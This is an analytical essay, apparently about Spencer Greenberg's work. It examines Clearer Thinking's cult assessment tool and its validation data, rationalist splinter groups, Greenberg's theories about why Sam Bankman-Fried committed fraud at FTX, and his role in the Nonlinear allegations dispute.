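Travis M. explains in *What makes something a cult?* how the tool turns this idea into a number. Clearer Thinking drew up 15 criteria from existing research on cults and its own study. Three concern whether the group withholds information from new members, discourages looking for it outside the group, and leaves confusions unresolved. Others cover the group's belief that it is special or has unique knowledge, its uncommon predictions and practices, and its demands for money, time and self-sacrifice. The rest concern how it treats former members, outside friendships and individuality, whether outsiders view it negatively,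 and whether it does things the surrounding culture would consider unethical. Users rate the group from 0 to 4 on each criterion. For outside information, 0 means members may look at anything, including sources that disagree with the group, and 4 means the group forbids or strongly discourages looking outside the group.

While the tool was still in development, LessWrong users were invited to rate groups they knew and see a rough cult score. Several objected to the scoring, and one wished that it did not give equal weight to harms, the groundwork for harms and mere weirdness. If all 15 criteria counted equally, the score would be the sum of the ratings divided by 60, times 100. An imaginary group with the maximum rating for odd predictions, odd practices, money and time, and 0 for everything else, would score 27. A group with the maximum only for blocking outside information, enforcing conformity,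 cutting off friends and shunning former members would also score 27, though most people would consider the second group much worse.

Another user disliked an exemption that let religious organisations ask for up to 10% of members' income without penalty, and ignored it when answering. The exemption would have been particularly unfair to EA, because a secular movement could be penalised for encouraging the same donation that a church could expect as a tithe without penalty. A third user's *World of Warcraft* guild scored 7% cult, apparently because its founder still led it. A fourth suggested asking about time as well as money. The 15 final criteria include time and do not mention founders, so the public criticism may have improved the tool.

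### What the 1,528 assessments show

In late 2025, about nine months after the launch, Hudson Silvério analysed the answers of 1,528 people who had completed the assessment. After giving the 15 ratings, users had also said how far they considered the group a cult, from 0% to 100%, a measure Clearer Thinking calls perceived cultishness. Silvério calculated how well each rating predicted it, using only current and former members of the group they rated.

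Discouraging outside information was the strongest single predictor of perceived cultishness. Unusual predictions were the weakest (r = 0.36), followed by unusual practices (r = 0.41). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in perceived cultishness that each accounts for, about 13% and 17% respectively.

Silvério also put all the ratings into one regression, which shows what each adds once the others are known. Conformity was the strongest predictor. A group rated one standard deviation higher on conformity, with its other ratings the same, was perceived as 0.14 standard deviations more cultish on average. Information control probably ranked lower in the regression because it overlaps with other criteria, such as discouraging close ties with outsiders. Unusual predictions and demands on time added nothing statistically significant. The regression accounted for 63% of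 the variation in perceived cultishness (R² = 0.63).

Travis M. counts this as some validation of the tool, and it does show that the criteria match what users mean by "cult". But each user supplied both the ratings and the verdict, so the analysis compares people's opinions with their other opinions about the same group. A contented member of a harmful group might see no control of information and no cult, and so answer 0 for the first and 0% for the second. Those answers would strengthen the correlation even though the tool had missed the harm. The data contain a hint of this problem, because current members gave lower cultishness ratings than former members who had described their groups in the same way.

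The order of the questions may also have increased the agreement. By the time users gave a verdict, they had spent several minutes reading Clearer Thinking's idea of a cult. In one case, the questions seem to have changed the intuition they were supposed to match. One of the LessWrong users who tried the earlier version first rated a group at 25%, realised partway through that the definition was very different from their own, and started again with 4%. The tool gave the group 3%.

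Testing whether the score detects harm would require comparing it with outside evidence, such as court findings or the health of former members, and checking how many harmless groups also score highly. Clearer Thinking's *The Cult Assessment Tool* nevertheless offers to tell users whether someone is "in a harmful cult". Travis M. is more careful, saying that a high score does not guarantee harm and that some harmful groups will score low. The sociologist Janja Lalich went further in a checklist of cultic characteristics that she submitted to the Parliament of Victoria in Australia, telling readers not to treat the list as a "cult scale".

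Peer reviewers might have raised these problems. When a listener complained that most of Clearer Thinking's research skips peer review, Greenberg answered that reviewers had rarely improved his papers much, that journals publish plenty of bad work, and that the process takes an enormous amount of time. His team usually tries new tools on 40 Americans and then on volunteer testers, and gets further criticism after publication. This is a reasonable way to find confusing questions but a poor way to check whether a cult score is right, because 40 random Americans are unlikely to include many people who have been in a cult.

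### Applying it to effective altruists and rationalists

Silvério's analysis gives no Cult Score for either community. Clearer Thinking published a chart of the groups that users assessed more than once, but it only shows how often people were curious about a group. Users were also curious about their own families and workplaces.

The results are still useful for judging the usual accusations. Outsiders often point to the strange things rationalists expect to happen. In *What's Wrong With the Rationality Community*, the economist Bryan Caplan complained that they treat "sci-fi scenarios" as serious possibilities because such scenarios appeal to logical minds. This criticism of their judgement may be right or wrong, but Silvério found that unusual predictions were the weakest indicator of whether members saw their group as a cult. A group's rating on this trait can also change while the group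 stays the same. Rationalists were warning about AI when few others were, and their warnings become less unusual as more people agree.

The demands that EA makes on its members are also a weak sign of a cult. Money, time and self-sacrifice came in the middle or towards the bottom of both rankings, perhaps because expensive hobbies and ordinary jobs demand them too. By Greenberg's own definition, a cult's leader gets much of the benefit from its members' sacrifices, but none of the 15 criteria measures who benefits. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to a malaria charity could therefore get the same rating for money as someone who gives it to a guru.

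Whether members feel free to read critics and disagree would matter more, but there is no good survey of this for either community. LessWrong hosts a page listing criticisms of itself, which would be unusual for a group that controls information.

Greenberg has made few direct remarks about how rationalists think, but some concern disagreement. In *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (Greenberg, 2022), he talked to Tom Chivers, a journalist who had written a book about the rationalists. Chivers liked the idea that they reward each other for reasoning well and admitting mistakes. Greenberg agreed that crediting people for finding flaws in an argument was valuable, but said that some then disagree just to score points. He added that others are afraid to post on LessWrong or the EA Forum because readers might criticize them harshly.

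He also suggested that "nerds" imagine a superintelligence as an extreme version of themselves that takes every instruction literally. Chivers replied that a superintelligence might understand exactly what we wanted and still not care.

While Chivers was researching the book, a user of a rationalist forum told others not to talk to him because the book would be a hatchet job. Scott Alexander publicly bet $1,000 that it would not be, and won. The user was trying to limit what outsiders learned about the group, not what members learned from outsiders, although both can come from the same distrust.

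### The rationalist splinter groups

The most detailed account of what goes wrong is about small groups on the edge of the rationalist community. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025, Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups, including Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival; Leverage Research, an independent research organisation; and the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Brennan is a rationalist and knew many of the interviewees, which brought unusual candour and an obvious risk of bias. Brennan considers the wider community "remarkably functional".

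The interviewees described some of the same things that the tool's users look for. When a follower objected to something the leader of Black Lotus had done, the leader would consult several other followers and send the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Even if three of the four he consulted thought he was wrong, the objector would never hear from them. Interviewees from several groups also described spending nearly all their time with other members, until nobody was left to tell them that an idea was crazy.

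But most of the interviewees insisted that isolation only made things worse, and that the core problem was the groups' beliefs. Brennan thinks the Zizians became violent because they adopted an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for this theory for years before anyone was hurt. One man accused of killing a witness seems to have had little contact with the group's central figure beyond reading her blog, so she had hardly any opportunity to control him.

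If Brennan is right, unusual beliefs matter more in these groups than Silvério's correlations would suggest. Both findings can be true, because a trait can help to cause harm without making members think of their group as a cult. Unusual beliefs may also be riskier among rationalists than elsewhere, because rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on whatever follows from a belief. Brennan adds that many EAs defer to more experienced EAs, which other EAs have often criticized, but that this has led to poorly thought-out views about charities rather than violence.

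Several interviewees thought consequentialism was one of the riskier ideas to take seriously. The leader of Black Lotus convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he was no longer depressed, so almost any sacrifice to help him seemed worth it. Only people willing to let one very large benefit outweigh everything else they cared about could accept this argument, and Greenberg warns EAs against that habit. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", things you shouldn't do even when you have a really good argument for them.

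Brennan also found that groups with a task in the outside world, such as learning to program or building a dome in the desert, tended to stay healthy, while groups that spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's psychology tended not to. None of the 15 criteria covers this. A question about it would be easy to add, but ten interviews, mostly about groups that had already gone wrong, can't establish how well it would work. One interviewee suspected that rationalists' disasters just make better stories, and that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else.

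## How he investigated FTX and Nonlinear

Greenberg tends to interview people when something goes badly wrong among effective altruists. His largest investigation was into FTX, whose founder was supposed to pay for the Regrants program.

### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrency, and controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX was supposed to keep its customers' deposits, not lend them out as a bank does. In November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet frightened FTX's customers, who rushed to withdraw their money and found they couldn't. MIT Sloan's *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (2024) reports that Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, admitted writing code that let Bankman-Fried divert customers' funds to Alameda. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024),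 the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, says that over a million people could not get their money out.

Singh and two other executives pleaded guilty. Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024. About two years later, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026) quoted a February post from his X account that praised Donald Trump's treatment of cryptocurrency companies.

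Greenberg published his first reconstruction 18 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Clearer Thinking's *The FTX catastrophe* (2022) opens with a timeline of about 50 minutes, followed by interviews with five guests, including the finance writer Byrne Hobart and the manager of a cryptocurrency hedge fund aligned with EA. The show notes have 40 references, including 17 tweets, some of which Bankman-Fried posted during the run on the exchange. Listeners could therefore easily check the sequence of events. But none of the guests' biographies lists a job at FTX or Alameda, so the episode is a weaker source on what people inside the companies knew or intended.

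### The three theories

In an essay on 11 November 2023, soon after the verdict, Greenberg asked how Bankman-Fried, who seemed to believe deeply in EA, could have done this. He used public records, Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*, his own slight acquaintance with Bankman-Fried, and confidential conversations with people who had worked with Bankman-Fried or been friends with him. He showed these people a draft so they could correct any mistakes in what they had told him. Readers can't check these accounts themselves, because they don't know who the sources were or whether any of them had fallen out with Bankman-Fried.

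The essay's central concept is deficient affective experience (DAE), which means having very little emotional empathy, very little capacity for guilt, or both. Most people would be distressed to see someone torture a dog, but a person with DAE might feel nothing, even while understanding that the dog was suffering and believing that the torture was wrong.

Greenberg does not think people with DAE are bound to behave badly. He lists five things that keep people from doing harm: empathy, guilt, imitation of others, beliefs about right and wrong, and fear of punishment. DAE weakens empathy, guilt or both. It may also weaken imitation, because people with less social fear have less reason to fit in. But beliefs about right and wrong and fear of punishment can still restrain them. He says he knows people with DAE who try to make the world better, and others who are "genuinely frightening".

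He then asked whether Bankman-Fried had DAE and whether he really believed in EA, which gives four combinations:

| | Sincere belief in EA | Feigned belief in EA |
|---|---|---|
| No DAE | Theory A | Left out |
| DAE | Theory B | Theory C |

In theory A, Bankman-Fried was reckless, incompetent and perhaps unlucky, but did not intend to defraud anyone. He may have justified his behaviour to himself through naive utilitarianism, which means breaking ordinary moral rules whenever, by a rough calculation, the results seem better. In theory B, he believed in EA but lacked feelings that would have held most people back. In theory C, he lacked those feelings and also faked the belief, as part of a long con for money, status or power.

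Greenberg left out the fourth combination because he couldn't explain why someone without DAE would have lied about believing in EA for so long, starting before FTX existed. Ambition is one possible reason, since people with normal consciences sometimes claim to support a cause because it brings them staff and goodwill. But MacAskill first met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when EA was barely known, and thinks Bankman-Fried may later have given away half of his income from the trading firm Jane Street. That would have been an expensive way to fake a belief, so it is more plausible that his belief was sincere but weakened as he became rich. MacAskill allowed for something like this, but the table doesn't include it.

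By April 2024 Greenberg favoured theory B. He told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried "very likely" believed in EA, or at least in utilitarianism, and that it was "reasonably likely" he had DAE or something like it. This is a lay inference, not a diagnosis, and Greenberg had met Bankman-Fried only a couple of times. Greenberg describes DAE as one component of psychopathy, and prefers the narrower term because people associate many other things with "psychopath".

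### How good the evidence for DAE is

The best evidence is what Bankman-Fried and a colleague said directly about his feelings. He once wrote that in many ways "I don't really have a soul" and that his empathy was arguably fake. In another passage, which Greenberg took from Lewis's book, Bankman-Fried said he could not feel pleasure, love or pride. FTX's chief operating officer, who spent about a month trying to work out what had happened, concluded that Bankman-Fried had "absolutely zero empathy".

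However, someone who feels almost nothing, including pleasure, might be depressed. In Clearer Thinking's interview, MacAskill also raised autism and the effects of ADHD or its medication as possible explanations. Greenberg replied that autistic people usually have plenty of empathy but may misread what others are feeling, and that depressed people usually have normal empathy even when they seem flat. MacAskill still considered DAE only a "maybe".

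Greenberg also counted Bankman-Fried's lies, his manipulation of others and the convictions themselves as evidence. One reader objected that many people lie and most of them do not have DAE. Greenberg answered that this was the wrong test. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, a ratio called the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(evidence | DAE) / P(evidence | no DAE)

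Any ratio above 1 supports DAE, so lying can be evidence for it even if most liars don't have it. Greenberg is right about this, but the reader was asking how strong the evidence was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of Bankman-Fried having DAE was 5% beforehand, and that each of five reports of dishonesty was twice as likely if he had it. If the reports were independent, they would multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32 and raise the probability to about 63%. If all five reflected only that he was a habitual liar, they might just double the odds, raising the probability to just under 10%. Lies to customers and lies to Congress probably overlap a great deal as evidence. The same reader noted that most of the list would be equally good evidence of narcissism. Greenberg said he had looked into narcissism and found less support for it.

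The evidence that Bankman-Fried felt little guilt is weaker. When he expressed guilt, the essay explained it as probably intellectual rather than emotional, because so much else suggested that he lacked empathy. But a person can have little empathy and still feel guilty. MacAskill recalled that after a management dispute at Alameda in 2017, Bankman-Fried wrote tens of thousands of words analysing his mistakes, though MacAskill now sees notable omissions in them. Greenberg replied that people can regret a mistake without feeling guilty about it. That is true, but he could use it to discount almost any apology. DAE requires only one of the two deficits, so Greenberg could be wrong about guilt and still right about DAE. But if Bankman-Fried did feel guilt, theory B needs an explanation for why it didn't stop him.

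### The theory he left out

More seriously, the table omits the possibility that Bankman-Fried was a sincere altruist with normal feelings who committed fraud on purpose, believing that the money would do more good in his hands. Dorf on Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the thread that runs from effective altruism to libertarianism* (2023) argues for this view, saying that he committed real crimes "in the service of his altruistic aims". When an EA Forum reader raised this possibility, Greenberg answered that he meant theory A to exclude intentional fraud, and that he did not consider this possibility one of the three most likely (*All of spencerg's Comments + Replies*).

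This omission favours DAE. The essay assumes that Bankman-Fried committed every crime the jury convicted him of, and fraud requires intent. Under Theory A, the only theory without DAE, he had no such intent, which contradicts that assumption. The other two theories both include DAE.

Trial testimony also counts against theory A. According to Blockworks' *He said, she said*, Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, testified that Alameda owed FTX customers about $10 billion in mid-June 2022. She said Bankman-Fried knew the true position and asked for "alternative ways of presenting" the balance sheet, and that she then prepared seven false versions.

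MacAskill had also considered whether the fraud was a deliberate utilitarian choice, and he half expected a spreadsheet weighing its costs and benefits to emerge at the trial, but none did. He also thought the fraud was a terrible bet even by utilitarian standards, and he found an old Facebook comment in which Bankman-Fried called it obvious that utilitarians should follow moral rules. He had been reading *Why They Do It*, in which the Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes argues that white-collar criminals seldom calculate and often act almost mindlessly, because the victims are distant and nobody around them objects.

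These are good reasons to doubt that Bankman-Fried worked out the expected value of fraud, but weaker reasons to doubt that he knowingly took the money and vaguely told himself it was for a good cause. If Soltes is right, people with ordinary feelings commit fraud fairly often, so DAE may not be needed to explain this case. Greenberg accepted that psychologically normal people commit massive frauds, and called DAE only a risk factor. Theory B may be true, but he has not shown that it is more likely than the theory he left out.

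### What he and MacAskill concluded for effective altruism

MacAskill was partly answering for his own conduct. He had been an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund throughout 2022, and had stayed silent while a law firm investigated the links between FTX and Effective Ventures, a charity whose board he sat on. Greenberg asked him about the early warnings from people who had left Alameda, and about a claim that MacAskill had threatened one of them. MacAskill said they had had a heated conversation about something else, and that the person did not think he had meant to intimidate them. He also said he had asked Singh in September 2022 whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh had said no. Greenberg raised the main accusations but did not press him hard on his answers.

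MacAskill and Greenberg disagreed about how to prevent another FTX. MacAskill wanted better governance, including boards, oversight and people willing to say no. He had heard that FTX didn't have a board. Greenberg agreed this would help but also wanted to identify people likely to do harm. He suggested multiplying a person's character by their incentives, and thought certain traits might make someone five or ten times as likely to commit a major fraud.

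Figures MacAskill quoted show why this would be difficult. He said that 1% or 2% of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator turn out to be fraudulent. Even if a trait raised that risk tenfold, at least 80% of the founders who had it would not commit fraud. Investors might reasonably watch such founders more closely, but refusing to work with any of them would mostly punish innocent people. Greenberg believes he has sometimes recognised a bad actor within a day of meeting them, though he admitted he may have forgotten his mistakes. Bankman-Fried seemed to him very smart, quick and overconfident, but he didn't get much of an impression beyond that.

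MacAskill also wanted EAs to stop assuming that people who give generously or avoid meat must be unusually honest. He now thinks it safer to assume that they are average except in their efforts to do good. He would like the movement to emphasize honesty and cooperation in its message, because it has sometimes treated them as an afterthought. Greenberg had noticed that younger EAs are often "really gung ho on utilitarianism", while senior ones talk about moral uncertainty and rules that nobody should break. MacAskill, whom newcomers are most likely to think of as EA's leader, once estimated his confidence in utilitarianism at about 3%.

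Greenberg writes in his essay that EAs almost universally condemn what Bankman-Fried did. One forum reader doubted this, and estimated that between a third and a half of the EAs they were close to were unsure whether fraud for a good cause was wrong. Greenberg replied that he had met hardly any who supported it, even in private. Both could be right, since a person can be unsure about fraud without supporting it. Psychologists later found that EAs were more accepting of harm for the good of many, which makes the reader's worry harder to dismiss, though they did not ask about fraud.

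### The Nonlinear dispute

Nonlinear is a small organisation that researches, funds and starts projects in AI safety. By December 2023 it had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum. On 7 September 2023, Pace (2023) published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which contained allegations from two former workers, identified by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with Nonlinear's leaders, Kat Woods, Emerson Spartz and Emerson's brother Drew. They alleged that they had received very little pay, had become isolated and financially dependent, had been pressured into doing things they regretted, and feared retaliation if they spoke out.

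In December Nonlinear replied with a long rebuttal and an appendix of about 200 pages. It said that it had put Chloe's terms in writing and that it covered her travel and living costs on top of $1,000 a month, a package worth about $70,000 a year. Pace had written that Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border. Nonlinear said the drugs were legal medicines from a pharmacy, and that Pace knew this. It also made claims about Alice's mental health and her disputes with earlier employers. Even if those claims are accurate, they cannot establish what happened to her at Nonlinear.

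Soon after Pace's post appeared, Greenberg wrote on the forum, as spencerg, that he had talked to nearly everyone involved, some of them during the events, and was on friendly terms with all of them. Pace had shown him a nearly final draft shortly before publication. Greenberg found what he considered very serious errors, sent corrections, and urged Pace to hold the post until Pace could review evidence that contradicted it.

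In his clearest example, the draft quoted hostile reviews from Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, as if they were about Emerson Spartz. They were about his former company after he had left it. Pace confirmed the mistake, said he had added the passage without much care, and replaced the quotations before publishing. Greenberg also said that a text exchange he had seen strongly contradicted another damaging claim, but that he could not give details for privacy reasons. One reader replied that if the claim was already in the public post, Greenberg could at least identify it.

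Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and worked with Pace, denied that they had rushed. He said the post had taken more than 1,000 hours of work, and that Greenberg had pointed out only two errors, both fairly minor. According to Habryka's records, Greenberg also had two calls with Pace in the week before publication, so he probably knew about the main allegations earlier than his comments implied. Habryka's strongest argument against delay was the risk of retaliation. He guessed that the sources feared stalkers, legal threats, calls to their families or attempts to get them fired, and thought publishing would help protect them.

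Greenberg and Habryka also disagreed about screenshots. Pace had reported Alice's claim that when she was ill with covid abroad, nobody in the house would go out to get her vegan food, so she barely ate for two days. Habryka wrote that Pace hadn't left out any screenshots he had. Greenberg replied that Pace did have some, and offered to prove it. Habryka then argued that evidence sent two hours before publication was different from evidence Pace had while writing. By then Woods had posted the screenshots in a comment. Nonlinear says they show that Woods offered to cook for Alice and that its staff went out for food while they were ill themselves. But a commenter called Tiresias read them and concluded that Alice's account was basically true. More time before publication would have given readers better evidence, but they might still have disagreed.

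Tiresias also objected to Greenberg's standards, arguing that even accurate reports of misconduct usually contain some mistakes, and that other victims will stay silent if readers dismiss a report that is 80% true. They added that people underestimate how biased they are in favour of accused friends. Greenberg agreed with much of this but still thought that false accusations against named people did serious harm.

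A short delay would have been a reasonable compromise, whichever of the allegations are true. Nonlinear had asked for a week, and Pace had first heard specific complaints about Nonlinear in March. One commenter pointed out that Nonlinear then took 96 days to publish its full response. But it could have produced the most important documents much sooner, as it did with the screenshots. That December, the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains argued that Pace should have waited for Nonlinear's evidence.

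### Different standards for the two cases

In the Nonlinear case, Greenberg wanted documents checked before anyone published damaging claims. But in his own essay on Bankman-Fried, he relied partly on anonymous sources, as Pace had, and published a damaging inference about Bankman-Fried's emotions that no document could confirm. He had some good reasons to treat the cases differently. A jury had already convicted Bankman-Fried, and Greenberg presented rival theories and evidence against each. He also told readers to consider most of the essay withdrawn if the convictions turned out to be wrong. However, the fraud convictions did not establish whether Bankman-Fried could feel guilt.

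Greenberg was also more forgiving of Nonlinear than of Pace. Nonlinear's response included a section of unflattering allegations about Pace, which Nonlinear called "completely unfair" to him and told readers not to take seriously. Greenberg defended the section as an obvious demonstration of how easily someone can make flimsy claims sound bad. Another commenter asked why Nonlinear had not chosen a different or anonymous example if it did not want readers to think badly of Pace. Pace had also warned readers that he had gone looking for negative information and that they should take this into account. If his warning did not excuse publishing claims he had not fully checked, Nonlinear's warning should not have excused publishing its allegations.

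When asked which allegations Nonlinear had disproved, Greenberg said he had not examined every row of its summary table in detail, but found its evidence compelling on the ones he did examine. He was right about the Glassdoor reviews, and he disclosed his friendships to readers. But his general support for Nonlinear's rebuttal should count for less than the specific errors he documented.

### The unfinished Leverage episode

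In September 2024 Greenberg asked EA Forum readers to help with a podcast episode on the original Leverage Research, one of the groups in Brennan's account of rationalist cults. He had known many of its members since it began but had never belonged to it. He wanted to explain what the group did and why it fell apart, and offered people either a recorded interview or an off-the-record conversation.

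One reader thought a podcast was the wrong format because the best-informed people might want to stay anonymous. Greenberg agreed that recorded interviews were not enough. He said he was also doing many unrecorded ones, after agreeing with each person on how he could use what they told him. When someone later asked whether the episode had come out, he said he had more than 18 hours of audio and was still working on it. As of June 2026, the LessWrong post list for spencerg had no announcement of its release.
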